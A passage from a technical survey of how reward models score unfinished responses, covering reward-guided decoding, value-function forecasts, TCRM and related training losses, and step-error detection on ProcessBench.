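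Nikulkov, and separately Qiu and colleagues, compared responses to the same prompt and got poor results. Quamar and colleagues don't say which kind of correlation they computed, so some of it may come from the offset. It's unlikely that all of it does, because AdaSearch depends on ranking candidates for a single prompt. It samples many versions of the next block and keeps the one with the highest partial score. On HH-RLHF, with the same computing budget, it beat the usual method of generating 30 complete responses and choosing the one with the highest final reward. It did so for all eight language models in the study, by 1 to 12 percentage points in win rate, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Those gains would be hard to explain if the partial scores were noise.

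The task may have helped, because AdaSearch was used here to produce harmless answers, and the first 32 tokens often show whether an answer will refuse a dangerous request. Errors in a long factual answer can come much later.

Architecture could explain much of the gap between AdaSearch's results and Nikulkov's. The bidirectional DeBERTa model scores each prefix as a separate text that usually looks finished, and its head normally takes its input from the same position as in training. A causal model scores bare prefixes at positions where training never used the head's output.

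Two findings suggest that architecture is not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues got good results for CARDS with a causal model. The reward model that Rashid and colleagues used for summaries has a DeBERTa architecture, yet its agreement with people on partial summaries was no better than chance. That test was small, so it is only weak evidence.

Nikulkov cuts responses at the halfway point, which can fall in the middle of a word or clause, so a low score might reflect the broken sentence. If so, his models could be more accurate at the ends of sentences. But AdaSearch cuts after a fixed number of tokens, which can also split a sentence, and its correlations are high.

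Qiu and colleagues tested the CARDS cuts with a Llama reward model and an entropy threshold of 3. Prefixes that ended a semantic unit before the one-third mark had a slightly higher correlation with the final reward than prefixes cut at exactly one third, but the correlation was still very weak. They point out that the CARDS experiments stopped at 128 tokens, while theirs went up to 192. Their test used only one prompt, so it can't rule out a benefit on average.

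Li and colleagues observed that longer prefixes tend to score higher, and CARDS raises its acceptance threshold as the response grows. Nikulkov cut each response at its own midpoint, so the longer response in a pair also had the longer prefix. If his models have the same tendency, some of their errors at the midpoint come from this difference in length.

A direct test would use one causal reward model and one set of preference pairs. It would cut each response both at the exact midpoint and at the nearest sentence end, then score each first half with and without an end token. If adding the end token raised accuracy sharply, reading the score at an unusual position would be the main problem. If only the sentence boundary helped, the CARDS explanation would be right. Until someone runs this test, the safest assumption is that an ordinary causal model's score at an arbitrary token is a poor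 predictor of which response people will prefer. Repeating Nikulkov's halfway test on a few hundred labelled pairs would show whether a particular model does better.

### Reward-guided decoding

Poor prefix scores are most costly when a system acts on them while it is still writing. Reward-guided decoding steers a language model without retraining it. ARGS, a version that Khanov and colleagues published in 2024, uses an ordinary reward model. At each step it takes the most probable next tokens and gives every candidate v the score

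log π₀(v | x, y₁…y_(i−1)) + λ · r(x, y₁…y_(i−1), v).

The first term is the log probability of v under the unchanged language model. The second is the reward model's prefix score after adding v, with a weight λ. ARGS then appends the highest-scoring candidate and repeats the process. (The method of Deng and Raffel works similarly, but they trained their reward model with a loss at every token.)

Suppose the text so far is "It is", and the language model assigns "Rome" a probability of 0.5 and "Milan" 0.1. Their log probabilities are −0.69 and −2.30. With λ = 1 and prefix scores of 2.3 for "Rome" and −2.0 for "Milan", the totals are 1.61 and −4.30, so ARGS picks "Rome" by a wide margin.

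The extreme model, which outputs zero until the last token, gives both candidates a reward of zero, so the language model's own probabilities determine which one is chosen. Rashid and colleagues point out that the reward then affects only the last token.

Noise does more harm. If it put the score for "Milan" 3 points above the score for "Rome", "Milan" would be selected despite being five times less likely. The wrong word would then stay in the text, and every later token would be conditioned on it.

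Rashid and colleagues report mixed results for ARGS. They scored 100 outputs per task with a reward model that reads complete responses. On Reddit summaries, ARGS averaged 1.57, against −0.11 for ordinary sampling from the most likely tokens. On dialogue it averaged −0.97 against −1.42, and on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, 0.01 against −0.18. The UltraFeedback difference is within the margin of error.

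Some of this gain may come from avoiding unlikely words rather than from useful information in the prefix scores, because ARGS always takes the top candidate while the baseline picks at random among likely tokens. The English-to-German translation test is fairer because its baseline also takes the most probable token each time. In that test, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, though the error margins of about 3.5 overlap.

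Retraining the reward model on partial responses, while still choosing tokens greedily, raised the summary score from 1.57 to 2.06 and the translation score from 29.4 to 33.2, but left the dialogue score at −0.97. Inaccurate scores for partial responses therefore seem to have limited ARGS's performance on at least some tasks.

They also make the extra computation less worthwhile. Rashid and colleagues estimate that, with ten candidates per step, running the DeBERTa reward model adds 4.3 times the computation of generation itself when the language model is GPT-2 Large. With the much larger Llama 2 7B, it adds about half the computation of generation.

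Methods that discard unfinished responses have a similar weakness. TreeBoN begins with many short openings, drops those with low scores, and writes several continuations of the rest. If it drops an opening by mistake, it loses every good answer that could have followed. Qiu and colleagues tried this search with an ordinary reward model and compared it with Best-of-N, which writes N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest final reward. With the same amount of computation, the search won 50.5% to 53% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so it was not clearly better than Best-of-N.

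## Prefix scores as forecasts of the final reward

A prefix score is easier to use when it has a definite meaning. It is usually defined as a forecast of the final reward, averaged over the complete responses that could follow the prefix. Several methods train the score to predict this average or something close to it.

### The value function

Reinforcement learning calls such a forecast a value function. For a policy π, a prompt x and the first k tokens of a response, it is

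V(x, y₁…y_k) = E[r(x, y) | x, y₁…y_k],

where π writes every token after position k. To compute it, one would let π finish the response a great many times, score each finished response and take the average. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses this definition with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The value is then the probability that the response will turn out safe.

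The values of different prefixes are comparable when the prompt is the same, but an ordinary reward model's prefix scores aren't guaranteed to be.

The increment at a token is now the revision of a forecast. Averaged over the tokens that π might write next, the revision is zero, because

V(x, y₁…y_k) = Σ π(v | x, y₁…y_k) · V(x, y₁…y_k, v),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. Both sides average the final reward over the same continuations, and the right side merely sorts them by their first token. If the revisions were positive on average, the earlier forecast would have been too low. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale.

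For the earlier question about the capital of Italy, an invented reward model gives 4 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. After "It is", the policy writes "Rome" 70% of the time and "Milan" 30%, and nothing it writes later changes the reward. The value before the city is 0.7 · 4 + 0.3 · 0 = 2.8. "Rome" raises the value to 4, a revision of +1.2, and "Milan" lowers it to 0, a revision of −2.8. The average revision is 0.7 · 1.2 − 0.3 · 2.8 = 0.

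The right token raises the forecast by less than half as much as the wrong one lowers it, because a right answer was already probable. The other 2.8 points of the right answer's reward are the value of the prompt under this policy and are not attributed to any token, so the increments measure only how much better or worse the response did than expected. "It" and "is" get zero, provided the chance of a right answer was 70% from the start.

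### Credit depends on the policy

Now let the policy improve until it writes "Rome" 99% of the time. The reward model, the prompt and the response are the same as before, but the credit is not:

| Chance of "Rome" | Value before the city | Increment at "Rome" | Increment at "Milan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | +3.60 | −0.40 |
| 70% | 2.80 | +1.20 | −2.80 |
| 99% | 3.96 | +0.04 | −3.96 |

A strong policy gets almost no credit for a right answer, because the value before the answer is already close to the full reward. Credit also depends on what the policy does afterwards. Suppose the 70% policy notices its mistake half the time and corrects it for the full 4 points. The value after "Milan" is then 2, the value before the city is 3.4, and the increments shrink to +0.6 for the right city and −1.4 for "Milan".

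So a token's credit depends on which policy the forecasts assume. The average credit is zero only for text written by that policy. For example, a writer who always chose "Rome" would gain 1.2 points every time against the forecasts for the 70% policy.

When a reward model learns from a fixed dataset, Nikulkov treats the distribution of responses in that dataset as the policy. In preference data, this is a mixture of preferred and rejected responses, often by several writers. The forecast for an unfinished answer therefore assumes that writers like these would finish it, and it may be too low if a much better assistant does. A clumsy opening that usually leads to a good answer has a high value, so the forecast is not a grade for the prefix alone, as Nikulkov notes.

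Averaging the final rewards of rollouts gives an estimate of the value for a particular policy, but it takes a lot of compute. In the 70% example, the final reward has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the average of 16 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.46. Running 16 rollouts at each token of a 400-token response takes 6,400 continuations, and the standard error is still too large to detect an increment of 0.04.

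*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) trains a separate prefix scorer to predict the expected final reward when a base language model completes the prefix. One version samples responses from the base model and uses each response's final reward as the target for its prefixes. Another can train on text from other sources but uses the base model to compute its targets. In both versions, the scores predict rewards for one base model, so a different base model needs a new scorer.

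### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

The reward model itself can also learn to forecast. Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), which Nikulkov published in April 2026, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on the final rewards and adds two penalties. With s_k for the prefix score after token k and s_n for the final reward, the penalties for one response are

L_lookahead = Σ (s_k − SG[s_n])²

L_smooth = Σ (s_k − SG[s_(k+1)])²,

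where both sums run from k = 1 to n − 1. The lookahead penalty compares each prefix score with the final reward, and the smoothness penalty compares it with the next prefix score. The total loss for a pair is the Bradley-Terry loss plus 0.01 times the lookahead penalties of both responses and 0.1 times their smoothness penalties. The architecture and the preference data stay the same.

SG stands for stop-gradient, so training treats the number in the brackets as a constant. If a prefix score is 1 and the final reward is 3, the lookahead penalty pulls the prefix score up but doesn't directly pull the final reward down.

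No prefix score can match the rewards of all the responses that might follow. Nikulkov's first lemma shows that the best compromise under squared error is their mean. In the 70% example, a score v has an expected penalty of

0.7 (4 − v)² + 0.3 v².

The derivative is 2v − 5.6, which is zero at v = 2.8, the value.

A second lemma covers smoothness, working backwards from the last token. The score just before the last token should be the mean of the possible final rewards, the score one token earlier should be the mean of those means, and so on back to the first token. Each score therefore equals the expected final reward given the tokens so far.

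This argument requires each score to be fitted only to the next score, not to the previous one. If training minimised all the squared differences jointly, each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. For example, if the score before "Rome" were 2.8 and the expected next score were 4, the score after "Rome" would be 3.4, and part of the credit for "Rome" would go to later tokens. The stop-gradient on the next score is there to prevent this.

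The two penalties correspond to the standard ways of learning a value function. Monte Carlo learning compares a prediction with the actual outcome, while temporal-difference learning compares it with the next prediction. Monte Carlo targets are noisy early in a response. For example, a good first paragraph gets a low target if the response later goes wrong, and only training examples with similar paragraphs can offset this. Temporal-difference targets are less noisy, but any error in the next prediction carries over into the target.

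Nikulkov tried each penalty alone on Llama 3.1 8B. Smoothness at its usual weight of 0.1 gave a halfway accuracy of 61.1%, and lookahead at 0.01 gave 77.9%. Together they reached 84.7% in his main results. A much heavier lookahead weight of 1.0 cut accuracy on complete responses from about 92.6% to 72.8%.

His case for the stop-gradient on the lookahead target is weaker. He writes that accuracy on complete responses falls faster without it, but his printed results show the opposite. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy is 90.8% without the stop-gradient and 88.3% with it. At a weight of 1.0, it is 83.8% without and 72.8% with. Either the labels on the two tables are swapped or the claim is wrong.

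The lemmas also assume that the training data covers the whole range of continuations of each prefix. In a preference dataset, most long prefixes occur once, with a single final reward. The model can only average over prefixes that it treats as similar, so the accuracy of its forecasts depends on how well it generalises. The model also forecasts its own final reward, so if that reward overvalues length, an accurate forecast will give credit to tokens that make a long answer more likely.

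### Bradley-Terry on partial responses

Rashid and colleagues proposed a different remedy for the arbitrary prefix scores that their theorem allows. They cut both responses of a preference pair at the same length i and apply the usual loss to the two prefixes:

L_i = −log σ(r(x, y_w,1…y_w,i) − r(x, y_l,1…y_l,i)).

The prefix of the winner counts as the winner. This looks crude, since the losing response may have had the better opening, but Rashid and colleagues don't claim that people would prefer the winner's prefix. Their Lemma 2 gives the score another meaning. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model,

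σ(r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2)) = P(response 1 beats response 2 | both prefixes).

The score difference is therefore the log odds that the first response will win. Two openings that lead to wins equally often should get the same score, regardless of how their particular pairs were labeled.

Odds of winning and expected reward can rank prefixes differently. Suppose prefix A always leads to a final reward of 1, while prefix B has a 30% chance of leading to a reward of 4 and otherwise leads to 0. B has the higher expected reward, 1.2. But its chance of beating A is 0.3 · σ(3) + 0.7 · σ(−1), or about 47%, so A has the higher log odds of winning.

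The increments also no longer average zero. Suppose a response has a 70% chance of beating a fixed rival, and the next token raises this to 90% three times out of four and lowers it to 10% otherwise. The average probability is still 70%, but the log odds rise from 0.85 to an average of 1.10, so the expected increment is +0.25.

The lemma can't hold exactly for every set of prefixes, either. For example, a third prefix, C, might always lead to a reward of 0. The score differences that give A a 53% chance of beating B and B a 64% chance of beating C imply that A beats C about 67% of the time, but the true chance is σ(1), or 73%. One score per prefix can't reproduce all three chances, so training can only approximate them.

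In practice, the method needs only a sample of the possible cuts. On Reddit summaries, generation guided by the retrained model reached an average reward of 1.64 with as many partial pairs as complete ones, and 2.32 with 1.5 times as many partial pairs as complete ones. Adding more partial pairs made no clear difference.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, question whether a prefix of the preferred response is also better than the matching prefix of the rejected one. They asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, as stand-ins for people, to compare prefixes of responses from HH-RLHF. The two models agreed with the label inherited from the full responses less than 45% of the time for five-token prefixes and less than 65% of the time for 50-token prefixes.

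The SP-PRM method filters pairs of partial responses with an existing reward model, dropping a pair if that model scores the rejected response's prefix higher. It weights each remaining pair by 1/H, where H is the entropy of the reference model's predicted preference. A score gap of 3 points gives a weight of about 5.2 and a gap of 1 point gives about 1.7, so the pair with the larger gap counts about three times as much.

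The resulting score combines a forecast of which response will win with an existing reference model's score for the text so far. It raised GPT-4's ratings of text from guided generation by 3.6% to 10.3%. It is harder to interpret as an attribution, and the previous section's objection applies to the reference model's own prefix scores.

Xie and colleagues also define an ideal called score consistency. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. Taken literally, this is too strong. For example, "It is" can begin both the best answer and the worst, while "The city" begins one in between. Comparing the middle answer with the best requires "It is" to score at least as high as "The city", and comparing it with the worst requires the reverse, so the two prefixes must tie.

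### Regression and temporal consistency

Some datasets give each text a numerical label, which makes forecasting more direct. The reward model in Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD), the method of Deng and Raffel, learned from 2 million comments that people had labelled for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Every prefix of a comment has the label of the whole comment as its target, and the loss is

L = Σ t (s_t − label)² / (1 + 2 + … + l),

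where l is the comment's length. In a comment of ten tokens, the complete text has 18% of the weight and the first token 2%.

*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) shows that when several texts share a prefix, the best score for that prefix is a weighted average of their labels. This is almost a value function with the dataset as the policy, but the weights favour short texts. A five-token prefix has a weight of 5/55 in a ten-token comment and 5/5,050 in a hundred-token one. If the short comment is toxic and the long one isn't, the best score for their shared prefix is 0.99. Equal weights would give 0.5.

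TC-λ is a loss for classifiers that update their prediction after each token. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, start from the fact that the probability of each class now should equal its average probability after the next token. This is the zero-average property again, for probabilities instead of rewards. The target for the prediction at token t of a text with T tokens is

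z_t = λ^(T−t) · label + (1 − λ) · [p_(t+1) + λ p_(t+2) + … + λ^(T−t−1) p_T],

where p_(t+1) and so on are the model's later predictions. With λ = 1, the target is the true label at every token, as in the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained. With λ = 0, it is the next prediction, except at the last token, which always uses the label. At λ = 0.95, a label 20 tokens away has a weight of 36% and one 100 tokens away less than 1%.

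Training a model to match its own later predictions can reduce the data needed. Maystre and colleagues analyse an artificial process that passes through several layers, each with W states chosen from at random, and then ends in one of two outcomes. Counting the outcomes that follow a first-layer state uses only the sequences that began there. Temporal consistency also uses sequences that began elsewhere and later reached the same states, which makes the squared error W times smaller when data are plentiful. Maystre and colleagues offer this result only as intuition, because long pieces of text almost never coincide exactly.

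The method seems to carry over to small models. On OHSUMED, a topic-classification dataset, TC-λ was right 33.7% of the time after four tokens, against 30.5% for training on the true label at every token. A model trained only at the last token was right 80.6% of the time on complete texts but only 16.7% after four tokens, barely better than always guessing the most common topic (16.0%). Ordinary reward models are similarly weak on partial texts. Maystre and colleagues used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the method scales.

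### The average or the best completion

A prefix's average reward over its possible completions can be low even when its best completion would score highly. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that both value functions and Bradley-Terry scores on partial responses may give a higher score to a prefix whose best completion is worse.

One example for value functions compares two prefixes. When the base policy completes the first, the reward is 6 half the time and −6 the other half, so that prefix has a value of 0. When it completes the second, the reward is always 4. The value function therefore scores the second prefix higher, even though the best possible response begins with the first.

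In the example against partial Bradley-Terry, the best response beats a second response, which beats two poor responses that begin exactly like the best one. The shared opening has one win and two losses against the second response's opening, so the model learns a win probability of one third for the shared opening and gives it the lower score. An opening's score therefore depends on how often its continuations in the dataset are poor, even if a much better continuation exists.

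Rashid and colleagues propose scoring a prefix by its best completion instead:

V(y₁…y_i) = max V(y₁…y_(i+1)),

where the maximum is over the next token. They argue that it makes no sense to improve a policy with a value function that depends on that same policy.

This objection is overstated. If the policy will write the rest itself, a 50% risk of −6 is a good reason to avoid the first prefix. A standard result in reinforcement learning also shows that choosing each token by the policy's own value function gives an expected reward at least as high as the policy's. The objection is stronger when the system can search many continuations and keep only the best.

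With best-completion scores, no token could earn a positive increment, because the score before it already assumes the best choice. "Rome" would earn 0 and "Milan" −4, whether the policy was right 10% or 99% of the time. Credit would no longer depend on the policy, but it would only measure how much each token lowers the best reward still achievable. Many errors would receive little penalty, since an ideal continuation can usually still recover from them.

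### How well TCRM forecasts

Nikulkov tested TCRM on the same held-out preference pairs as his ordinary reward models. He also adapted TC-λ to preference data by adding a squared-error version of its penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. The gain in the table is TCRM's halfway accuracy minus that of the ordinary reward model with the same base.

| Base model | TCRM, final token | TCRM, halfway | Gain halfway (points) | TC-λ, halfway |
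|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 84.2% | 63.5% | 15.5 | 52.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 57.6% | 5.3 | 54.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 78.1% | 27.7 | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.4% | 74.3% | 22.3 | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.6% | 88.7% | 28.6 | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.6% | 88.9% | 28.8 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% | 84.7% | 33.6 | 71.7% |

Making the prefix scores meaningful raises accuracy halfway through a response for every model, while accuracy on complete responses, which is the number developers use, stays within 0.6 points of the ordinary version's.

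The abstract reports an improvement from 50% to 88.9%, but the two figures come from different base models. The 88.9% is for Qwen3 32B, and the ordinary reward model with the same base scored 60.1%. The largest gain for a single base model is 33.6 points, for Llama.

Prefix scores from larger models generally forecast the final reward better, but the improvement with size is uneven. Halfway through a response, the 0.6B model's scores are better forecasts than the 1.7B model's, and the 4B model's are better than the 8B model's. The sharp improvement between 8B and 14B may partly reflect the smaller training batches used for the two largest models.

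Forecasts get worse on unfamiliar data. Halfway through the responses, a TCRM model trained on the main dataset, Skywork's preference pairs, ranked 84.6% of new pairs from that dataset correctly, compared with 71.1% on UltraFeedback and 58.0% on HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on complete responses fell by slightly more, from 92.1% to 75.4% and 62.6%, so the forecasts transfer about as well as the final rewards. This test only covers rankings, so it doesn't show that a score of 2 still means an average final reward of 2 when a different policy writes the rest of the response.

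High halfway accuracy may partly reflect recognisable style, though Nikulkov doesn't test this. If preferred and rejected responses in a dataset tend to come from different language models, the first few sentences may identify the source, which helps predict the label. This information would improve the forecast, but the early tokens would then get credit for revealing which model wrote the response rather than for their content. The drop in accuracy on other datasets fits this explanation, but it also fits a general loss of accuracy, because scores for complete responses become less accurate too.

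Early text can be informative even when the same model wrote every response. Maystre and colleagues trained a verifier on one language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. After eight tokens, it distinguished correct from incorrect solutions almost 70% of the time. Repeating Nikulkov's halfway test on pairs of responses from a single model would show how much of TCRM's advantage remains.

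### Whether the scores are true expectations

Ranking two prefixes correctly is easier than forecasting their rewards. Nikulkov checks the forecasts in three ways, at 100 points along each response.

Bias is the average of the prefix score minus the final reward. Scores start too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, and both errors shrink as the response goes on. Even a perfect forecast would show this pattern. In the 70% example, the value of 2.8 is 1.2 too low for responses that will say "Rome" and 2.8 too high for those that will say "Milan". These errors cancel only when the two groups are averaged in the right proportions, so the separate curves aren't enough to show whether the scores are biased.

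The squared error also falls smoothly along the response, as it should when information accumulates. For rejected responses, it drops quickly at first and then slowly. Nikulkov suggests that some rejected responses contain an obvious early mistake, while others lack the right answer, which only becomes clear near the end. The squared error doesn't reach zero before the end token, where the score often jumps. This jump can be legitimate, since the response could have continued and become better or worse until the end token.

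The most demanding check is whether the forecast error, s_n − s_k, is correlated with the score s_k. If the score is a true expectation, there should be no correlation, since otherwise one could use the score to predict its own error and improve it. Nikulkov finds a positive correlation, so high prefix scores tend to be followed by even higher final rewards.

This means the forecasts are too close together. Suppose the true average final rewards after two prefixes are 1 and 3, and the model predicts 1.5 and 2.5. The order is right, but the gap is only half as large as it should be, and later tokens have to make up the difference. Early tokens then get too little credit and later ones too much. If the shortfall were consistent, one could measure it on held-out responses and rescale the prefix scores to correct it. Nikulkov lists better calibration as future work.

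He also treats TCRM's small average squared distance between prefix scores and final rewards as the strongest evidence that it approximates the expectation. For Qwen3 32B, this distance falls from 2.10 to 0.34. The comparison is doubtful if the models use different score scales, which is again an inference. Halving every score would leave all rankings unchanged but cut the squared distance to a quarter. The penalties encourage such shrinking, at least indirectly, because the same weights produce the prefix scores and the final reward.

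A low average squared distance can be misleading, as one of Nikulkov's experiments shows. A model trained with a lookahead weight of 3.0 and no stop-gradient has an average squared distance of only 0.01, far below that of any model in his main results, but it ranks complete responses correctly just 83.6% of the time, against 92.5% for the standard TCRM version. Its scores have probably collapsed into a narrow range. Dividing the squared distance by the variance of the final rewards would allow a fairer comparison.

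Another measure that doesn't depend on scale is the squared distance to the final reward divided by the average squared increment. For true expectations, this ratio equals the average position, in tokens, at which the forecast changes, with larger changes counting more. If the changes were spread evenly over a 400-token response, it would be about 200. Nikulkov's figures for Llama 3.1 8B give about 1.5 for the ordinary model and 20 for TCRM, so the improvement is not just a change of scale. But unless most of the information about the reward comes in the first few dozen tokens, much of TCRM's movement from token to token is still noise that later tokens undo.

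## What reward trajectories show

Much of the token-to-token movement in TCRM's scores is noise, but the large movements may still occur at tokens where a change in score makes sense. Nikulkov published trajectories for several short answers, and most of their sharp rises and falls are easy to explain.

### Lists, capitals and algebra

One prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The response is "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with a 10 where the 8 should be. Nikulkov scored it with an ordinary reward model and a TCRM model, but doesn't name their base model. The ordinary model's scores are noisy along the list and become meaningful only near the end token. The TCRM score falls sharply at the 10, then partly recovers over the remaining numbers, which are correct.

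The forecast can recover even though no later number can repair the list, because it averages over all the ways the list could continue, including worse ones. A writer who believed the 10 was correct might go on with 15 and 25. Once 13 appears, those lists are ruled out and the forecast can rise. On this reading, the increment at 13 means that the response is turning out less bad than forecast.

Another response lists eleven numbers when the prompt asks for ten, and the TCRM score falls at the eleventh. The score may fall because the response no longer matches the prompt, or because the model gives long lists lower scores in general. Scoring the same response with a prompt that asks for eleven numbers would show which explanation is right.

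For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", Nikulkov used a TCRM model based on Qwen3-32B and scored five answers:

| Response | Trajectory |
|---|---|
| Rome | Highest final reward of the five |
| It is Rome | Falls during "It is", rises sharply at "Rome" |
| Rome, also known as The Eternal City | Falls after "Rome", then partly recovers |
| Rome, GA | Falls after "Rome" |
| Rome, also known as The City of Love | Falls after "Rome" |

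Nikulkov interprets the drop in reward during "It is" as a preference for direct answers. The final rewards support this interpretation, because "Rome" alone ends with a higher reward than "It is Rome".

The true suffix lowers the score at "also known as", when the response has said nothing false but could still end in a mistake, such as "The City of Love", a nickname usually given to Paris. When the correct nickname appears, that risk is gone and the score partly recovers. The recovery is incomplete, so the model also seems to apply a lasting penalty for information that the user didn't request.

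The two "also known as" answers are identical up to "The", so the whole difference between their final rewards comes from the last few words.

The algebra example is a five-step solution to a problem that states that x + y = 3 and that x is greater than y by 1, and asks for x. Steps 1 and 2 correctly derive 2y + 1 = 3. Step 3 wrongly goes from 2y = 2 to y = 2, and the later steps build on this to reach x = 3 instead of 2. Nikulkov scored the solution with a TCRM model, again without naming its base, and applied a sigmoid to the score at the end of each step. The resulting values stay flat through steps 1 and 2 and drop sharply in step 3. The per-token scores also drop where the solution introduces the error. In the correct version of the solution, the score stays high.

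He suggests reading the sigmoid loosely as the probability that every step so far is correct. The prompt's arbitrary offset could partly explain a high, flat line, but it doesn't affect whether the line drops.

These are a few short examples with obvious faults, and only the Fibonacci plots include an ordinary model for comparison. Other token-level scores can look worse. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) shows scores for a response whose third sentence has little to do with the prompt. A model trained to score sentences gave lower scores to the irrelevant text, while the scores of a token-level model didn't follow relevance closely. This is also a single example, from a paper that advocates scoring sentences.

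### The jump at the end token

In both kinds of model, the score often changes abruptly at the end token. An ordinary reward model is trained only on the score at that token, so a large final jump may show only that the untrained score just before it was far off.

Under TCRM, the jump at the end token can be legitimate because the response could still have continued. Suppose that after "It is Rome" the policy stops half the time, for a reward of 4, and otherwise adds a suffix, for an average reward of 2. The value before the end token is then 3, and stopping raises it to 4, so the end token gets +1 for ruling out the suffixes. If the user had asked for an essay and the response stopped after one paragraph, the end token would lower the score, because a longer response would probably have been better.

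But if TCRM's forecasts are still too close together at the last word, the end token will also get credit that belongs to earlier tokens.

To estimate how much of the jump at the end token reflects completeness, one can cut the response off after each sentence in turn and compare the scores with and without an end token. If adding the token changes the score by about the same amount everywhere, even after a sentence that clearly needs a continuation, the jump mostly reflects the change in the position where the score is read.

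Under TCRM, much of the separation between preferred and rejected responses comes before the end token. Nikulkov's halfway accuracies roughly indicate the timing. At the midpoint, the TCRM version of Llama 3.1 8B has about four fifths of its final accuracy advantage over guessing (50%). The share is about two fifths for Qwen3 0.6B and under 3% for the ordinary Llama model, so nearly all of the ordinary model's separation comes in the second half.

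### Do the drops fall on real errors?

A larger test needs many responses with known errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, generated by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct. The problems come from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly harder competition problems).

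The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. Three of them checked each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more annotators until three gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed, which suggests that even experts find it hard to agree on where a solution goes wrong.

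Only the first error counts because it is ambiguous whether later steps are correct. If a step gives x = 2 instead of x = 3, the next step may apply valid algebra to the wrong number.

Each model receives an F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, a for solutions with an error and c for correct ones:

F1 = 2ac / (a + c).

A model's answer on a faulty solution counts as correct only if it identifies the exact step containing the error. A model that never reports an error accepts every correct solution but finds no errors, so its F1 is zero. Math-Shepherd-7B, an early process reward model (a model that scores each step), finds the error in 32.4% of faulty GSM8K solutions and accepts 91.7% of correct ones. Its F1 is 47.9, much closer to the lower figure.

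To judge individual steps, a reward model needs a rule that turns its scores into verdicts. Nikulkov compared the score at the line break after a step with the score at the end of the previous step. He tried the difference between the two scores, the difference between their sigmoids, and the ratio of their sigmoids. A step passed if the result was above a threshold. Following the procedure of Zheng and colleagues, he chose the rule and threshold that gave each model its highest F1 on GSM8K.

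Adding an offset to all of a prompt's scores changes the sigmoid differences but not the raw ones. If the score falls from 3 to 1, the raw difference is −2 and the sigmoid drops by 0.22. An offset of 5 makes that a fall from 8 to 6, so the raw difference is still −2, but the sigmoid drops by only 0.002. A single threshold on the sigmoid drop could therefore catch an error for one prompt and miss the same error for another.

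The table gives F1 scores from Nikulkov's paper. ImplicitPRM computes step scores from language model probabilities, and its reference-free version needs only one language model when scoring. All the models except the last are based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCRM | General preferences | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 |
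| ImplicitPRM-DPO, reference-free | Final answers | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| ImplicitPRM-DPO | Final answers | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| TCRM | Final answers | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

(The four scores in the first row actually average 23.5, so the printed 23.7 is slightly off.)

TCRM trained on mathematical outcomes has the highest average among the models trained without step labels, so its reward drops do carry information about errors. However, its lead over ImplicitPRM is small and depends on GSM8K, the dataset Nikulkov used to choose the thresholds. On the other three datasets, TCRM averages 36.9 and the reference-free ImplicitPRM averages 37.8. Choosing the thresholds also used GSM8K's step labels, of which there are about 400, so the evaluation isn't entirely free of step supervision.

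The gap to the step-labelled model is much larger. Size explains some of it, since that model has 72 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter version still averages 73.5. More fundamentally, a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A model could perfectly predict whether the final answer will be right without lowering its score at those errors, and ProcessBench would count each such case as a miss.

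An error can also cause little drop in the forecast. On a hard problem where most attempts fail, the forecast starts low and has little room to fall. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of labels based on rollouts, which measure how likely the rest of the solution is to succeed and so make the faulty step hard to locate.

### Newer results on ProcessBench

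Jia and colleagues also train on final answers only, but they build in the assumption that a single wrong step spoils a solution. Their model, LCA, gives each prefix a probability p_t of containing an error. Training combines these into one number,

p = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t proportional to e^(p_t/α),

and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong. The constant α controls how strongly the most suspicious prefixes dominate. With α = 1 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 0.54, between the plain average of 0.4 and the maximum of 0.9.

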